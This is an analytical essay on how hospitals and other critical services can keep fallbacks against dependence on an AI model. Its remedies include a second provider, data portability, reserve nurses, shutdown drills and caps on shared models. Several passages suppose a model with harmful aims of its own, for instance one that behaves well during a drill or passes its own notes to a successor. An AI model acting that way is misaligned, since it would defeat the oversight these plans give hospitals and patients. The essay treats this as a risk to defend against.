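The plan should cover adoption too. At first, the model advises and the nurses decide. Later, the model handles routine cases, but the hospitals keep every nurse. They may reduce the triage staff only after running the emergency rooms for a weekend without the model, and only to the number they needed that weekend. If a later test goes badly, they go back a stage.

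The promises about price and notice restrain the provider. The condition on staff reductions limits dependence on AI as a whole. A plan restrains a model with its own aims only if the hospitals can block the model's access immediately and without the provider's agreement.

The plan's main drawback is that it delays savings. If staff cuts would save $10 million a year and the plan postpones them by 18 months, the hospitals give up $15 million. Managers under pressure to save money may then waive the test, so the hospitals' board should have to approve any waiver and record the reason. The plan can also become outdated, because staff keep finding new uses for the model. A government order can override the provider's promises, and a bankrupt provider may be unable to keep them without a resolution plan.

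How much freedom a model has could also depend on the circumstances. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four kinds of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, matched to the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. They argue that AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises unlike anything in its training. On that view, a triage model that makes routine decisions in normal conditions should go back to advising after an earthquake. But nurses would then have to take over when they are busiest, so a fallback planned for quiet periods would be too small.

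### A second provider

A contract with a second provider gives the hospitals an alternative. In the earlier bargaining example, an equal rival cut what a hospital without triage staff conceded from 35 a year to 4, so such a hospital should be willing to pay up to 31 a year to keep a rival ready.

To make switching practical, Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's applications and the models they use, so that engineers can redirect requests to another provider without rebuilding each application. He also advises firms to avoid features that only one provider offers wherever they may need to switch providers. Firms may then have to give up some of the best features, and if they buy the layer from another company, they could come to depend on that company.

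The second model also needs regular use, because a contract alone does not show that it can do the job. The hospitals could send it a fifth of their bills, but sending it a fifth of their triage cases might harm patients. If they saw 1,000 emergency patients a day, and the main model missed two serious cases in every 1,000 while the second missed three, sending a fifth of patients to the second model would lead to 73 more missed cases a year.

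Instead, the second model could triage every patient without anyone acting on its answers. The hospitals would pay for the extra computing but put no patients at risk. They could also compare the two models continuously. If the models began to disagree more often, engineers would know to check whether the provider had quietly substituted a cheaper version, or whether the main model was doing better work where it had more access.

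This remedy mainly restrains the provider. It fails if both companies use the same cloud host, or if the second has promised the same spare capacity to all its customers. It also does nothing to preserve the nurses' skills, and it may encourage the hospitals to let more of them go because it makes AI seem safer.

### Taking data, prompts and tools along

The hospitals can switch providers faster if they own what they have built around the model. That includes patients' records, the history of past decisions, the prompts (written instructions) that staff have refined, and the tools that let AI agents look up an appointment or send a bill.

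Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers some of these rights when they leave a cloud provider. A customer has to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days while keeping the service running. If the provider can show that meeting this deadline is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer also gets at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

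The Act covers the data a customer puts into a service or generates by using it, but not the provider's trade secrets. The hospitals could therefore take their records and the model's past answers, but probably not a version of the model that the provider had adjusted for them. A company that rents out basic computing must help departing customers get comparable results elsewhere. Providers of more complete software mainly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. These rules do not make a rival's model as good at triage or speed up a health regulator's approval of it.

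Prompts are easy to copy but may work badly with a different model. The hospitals would gain more from a large set of past cases with agreed answers, because engineers could test a new model on them and rewrite the prompts until it passed. Common standards for connecting models to tools also help. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Engineers can therefore connect a hospital's booking system once and use it with several companies' models.

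These measures cost little compared with keeping spare staff, but they restrain only the provider. They could even help a model with aims of its own, if the notes it wrote for itself moved to the next model along with everything else. The hospitals should export the facts about their patients and have a person review any instructions the old model wrote.

### Keeping people who can do the work

A human fallback can restrain all three possible holders of leverage, but it is expensive. Suppose the ten hospitals would need 200 nurses to triage everyone by hand. They decide to keep 60, who could handle the most urgent patients while ambulances took others elsewhere and clinics postponed routine visits. At $120,000 each, the 60 nurses would cost $7.2 million a year. They could do other nursing work most of the time, which would offset some of that cost.

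A plan like this needs a clear minimum level of service. PCAST (2024), which advised the American president on science and technology, recommended that critical industries set "minimum viable delivery objectives" for the services people need every day. For the hospitals, the objective might be that a nurse assesses every patient with chest pain within ten minutes, even if someone with a sprained ankle waits until morning. PCAST also proposed ten measures of resilience, including the ability to switch to manual operation, the time needed for a hard restart, and failures that several systems share.

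The nurses also have to practise. Each could spend one shift a week making decisions before seeing the model's answer. New nurses need more of this than experienced ones, because they may never have triaged a patient alone.

The fallback can also fail because demand grows. If the model works so well that the hospitals go from 1,000 emergency patients a day to 1,500, a reserve of 60 nurses is too small even if none of them has left or lost any skill. The plan should tie the number of nurses to the number of patients. An accountant may still see the reserve as waste in a year when the model never fails, so a regulator might have to require it.

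### Switching the model off on purpose

A withdrawal drill tests whether the other remedies work. Hospitals can make drills safer by starting at a single site and leaving the model running in the background. Nurses make every decision, and the model alerts them only if it detects an emergency they have missed. But other software can still reach the model during this kind of drill, so the drill will not reveal every hidden connection. Hospitals also need to shut the model down completely from time to time, with extra staff on duty.

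People who do the work should help design these drills. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on protecting essential services, effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity, so technical experts need to work with the people who keep water, power and healthcare running. For example, a software engineer who knows which computers will stop may not know that the paper forms are in a locked cupboard, but a triage nurse would.

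Only a drill in which nurses take over, without a second model, prepares the hospitals to manage without AI. Regular drills also make shutdown routine, so managers who become suspicious of a model can shut it down without taking an unprecedented step. But a model with aims of its own might recognise a drill and behave well until it ended.

The drill results are commercially sensitive. If the provider learns that the hospitals struggled after six hours, it knows how badly they need its service and can ask for more at the next renewal. The hospitals should report the results to their regulator but not to the provider. They should also watch for managers who keep postponing drills, since the hospitals most afraid to run one probably have the weakest fallback.

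### Caps and charges on shared models

A hospital can prepare for losing its own model and still ignore the risk it adds for other hospitals by choosing the same model they use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a mathematical case for limiting this kind of shared reliance among financial firms. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity.

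They begin with accidents. If many firms have unrelated faults, the losses average out. If they share a model, one fault can hit them all, and adding more firms does not dilute it. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by the average loss per user in the worst 5% of outcomes. When a shared failure is no more than 5% likely and there are many users, the formula is:

Loss in the worst 5% = (chance of shared failure / 5%) × loss per user + ordinary loss per user

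In one illustration, a failure shared by every firm using the same AI model has a 3% chance of happening and would add a loss of 1 to each firm's ordinary losses of 0.15. The average loss per firm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.75, whether a thousand firms use the model or a million. If the firms' faults were all unrelated, that figure would fall towards 0.15 as the number of firms grew.

Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. An attacker who breaks into a shared model can harm all its users at once, so more users make it a more attractive target. In another of their illustrations, the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of users:

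| Users of the shared model | Chance of a successful attack | Loss per user in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 5% | 1.15 |

Each new user of a model increases the risk to its existing users but isn't charged for that added risk. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue for caps on how far firms may concentrate on one model, and for a charge that rises with concentration, like the capital surcharge on the most important banks. They note that existing rules in Europe and Britain require firms to assess concentration but do not limit it.

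The result assumes that the attacker is rational and knows how the system works, that the prize grows with the number of users, and that the attack does not become more expensive as the provider grows. The last assumption is questionable, because a provider with more customers can spend more on security. If doubling the number of users also doubled the attacker's costs, the chance of an attack would stay the same. The danger of a shared failure would remain, but new users would no longer increase it. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from real attacks.

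Their argument is about failures and attacks, but a cap would also reduce a provider's leverage by keeping rivals in business. However, it could force some users to rely on worse models. Suppose 100 emergency rooms, each with 100 patients a day, all want the best triage model, which misses two serious cases per 1,000 patients. A regulator lets only 40 of them use it, and the other 60 have to use models that miss three. The cap would cause six more missed cases a day, so it makes sense only if the alternatives are nearly as good or the danger of a shared failure is very large.

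A charge is more flexible, since hospitals that benefit most from the best model can keep using it. But a provider whose customers cannot leave will add the charge to their bills. A regulator could prevent some of this by waiving the charge for each customer that has shown in a drill that it can switch. The provider would then save money by helping its customers prepare to leave.

A cap or charge on individual models does not limit dependence on AI as a whole. A regulator could instead limit how much essential work any AI may do without a fallback, though it would then have to decide which work is essential and inspect the fallbacks.

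### Several providers with the same weakness

A cautious hospital might use three suppliers and believe it was safe, even if all three ran on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives examples of errors that insurers could share in this way. A shared model might misrepresent one type of building in every insurer's calculations, or mistake a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed.

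To measure the problem, the paper suggests that researchers give insurers' systems the same properties and storms, first using a shared model and then separately trained ones, and compare how often the predictions go wrong together. They would then repeat the test after each insurer had adjusted the shared model with its own claims, to see how much of the common error remained. One argument the paper gives for sharing a model is that when the provider corrects a fault, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

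Separately trained models can also make the same mistakes, because companies use similar methods and much of the same public text. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for a group of AI monitors that applies equally well to triage models whose answers a hospital averages. If each model's errors vary by the same amount, and any two models' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging N models leaves this share of the original variance:

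Remaining variance = (1 − r) / N + r

If the models' errors are unrelated (r = 0), averaging the outputs of five models leaves 20% of a single model's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60%, and averaging a thousand still leaves slightly more than 50%. A hospital with two very different models may therefore be safer than one with five similar models.

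AI agents that have nothing in common can also fail together if they influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they start to act alike even if each runs on a different model. For example, trading agents from ten companies might all sell because they see the others selling. Using more varied models does not solve this, but changing how the agents interact might, for instance by hiding their decisions from one another.

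Shared aims would be harder to detect than shared errors. If ordinary training gave one company's model an unwanted aim, similar training might do the same at another company. Nobody knows how likely this is, but a second provider is weaker protection against a misbehaving model than against an expensive one. The best fallback depends on what has gone wrong:

| What goes wrong | Another provider's model | Older open-weight model on the hospitals' own computers | Trained nurses |
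|---|---|---|---|
| The provider triples its price | Works | Works if it is good enough | Work at a reduced level of service |
| The cloud host fails | Works if it uses a different host | Works | Work |
| A government blocks exports | Works if it comes from elsewhere | Works, since the hospitals already have a copy | Work |
| Models share an error from training | May fail too | May fail too | Work if they have not learned from the models |
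| A model has harmful aims | May share them | May share them | Work if they notice in time |

### Work that people never did

The nurses appear in every row of the table because people triaged patients long before AI existed. Some future systems will do work that nobody has ever done by hand. Suppose an electricity company uses AI to control a million home batteries, and the AI sends them 100,000 instructions an hour. If a trained operator could send 50 an hour, the company would need 2,000 operators on every shift, so keeping a few experts in reserve would not help.

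Work like this is not always a problem. If an AI system warns doctors of an infection hours before any person could detect it, a hospital that loses the system goes back to its old standard of care. More patients will die than with the AI, but no more than before the hospital had it, provided the doctors have kept their other skills. But the electricity company may be unable to go back, because its customers have bought electric cars and its old power stations have closed. A human fallback stops being realistic when people cannot do the work fast enough and the older way of meeting the need is gone.

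The company would still have other options. Each battery could follow a simple fixed rule whenever instructions stopped, such as holding its charge until the grid's frequency fell. The company could keep an older model on its own computers. It could also plan a reduced service that kept power flowing to hospitals and water pumps while homes took turns going without. In 1981, airlines kept flying without most air traffic controllers partly because they halved their peak schedules.

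The company could also limit how much any one system controls. Grid operators generally keep enough reserve power to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station. By the same rule, no AI system should control more electricity than the grid could lose without warning. To let a system control more, the company would first have to buy more reserve power. This cap would depend on the damage a failure would do rather than on market share.

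If even a reduced service is impossible without the system, the system is indispensable and some leverage will remain. Shelby recommends exit planning, direct attention from the board and engineering work to make the system easier to replace. That can take years. In the meantime, a duty to keep serving customers, with an exception for safety, would restrain the provider but give much less protection against the system itself. It is therefore best to find out whether a system will have a fallback before building something like a power grid around it.

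### Is the redundancy worth its cost?

The best argument against these remedies is that people could die because of them. In the MIRI essay's hypothetical hospital, AI raises the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200. The managers would need a very good reason to delay installing the AI for ten weeks while they prepared a fallback, because 1,000 people would die whom the AI would have saved.

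But a hospital can usually keep a fallback without delaying its use of AI. Managers could install the system at once and delay laying off staff, so patients would benefit from the first week. This would cost the hospital money that it could have used to save lives in other ways.

The ten hospitals' reserve of 60 nurses costs $7.2 million a year. Suppose that losing the model for a week would harm 140 patients without the reserve and seven with it. If the chance of such a week is 5% a year, the reserve protects an average of 6.65 patients a year. If the same money spent on cancer screening would protect ten patients a year, the hospitals should choose screening. The reserve would protect more patients than screening only if the chance of losing the model for a week were above about 7.5% a year.

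That calculation leaves out the provider's leverage over prices. Suppose that without the reserve, the provider could charge the hospitals an extra $3 million a year. The reserve then costs them only $4.2 million in total, enough to protect about 5.8 patients through screening. The reserve is now the better choice, although the chance of an outage has not changed.

The chance of losing the model is the least reliable number in the calculation, particularly if every hospital might lose AI at the same time, because nobody has enough experience to estimate it well. The case for paying is strongest where harm would begin within hours, staff would take years to replace, and neighbouring hospitals couldn't help because they would have the same problem. Triage meets all three conditions. For billing, which meets none, a second provider and a good copy of the data are probably enough, since the hospitals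 can manage for two weeks without sending bills.

Competition makes it harder to keep a reserve voluntarily, because a hospital that pays for spare nurses has higher costs than one that does not. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of cyber defence at 200 connected firms, each firm similarly protected itself but ignored the harm it could pass on to others. Requiring each firm to invest the amount that was best for the group cut the expected harm by 39%. The size of that reduction depends on numbers Nagaraj and Lee chose, but the reason for a common rule applies to hospitals too. If every hospital has to keep some triage nurses, none loses business by doing so.

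A regulator can let the hospitals keep fewer nurses in reserve if several years of drills show that other models can take over safely and that outages are rare and short. If it allows the cuts before then and the estimates prove too optimistic, the hospitals will need several years to train replacements.
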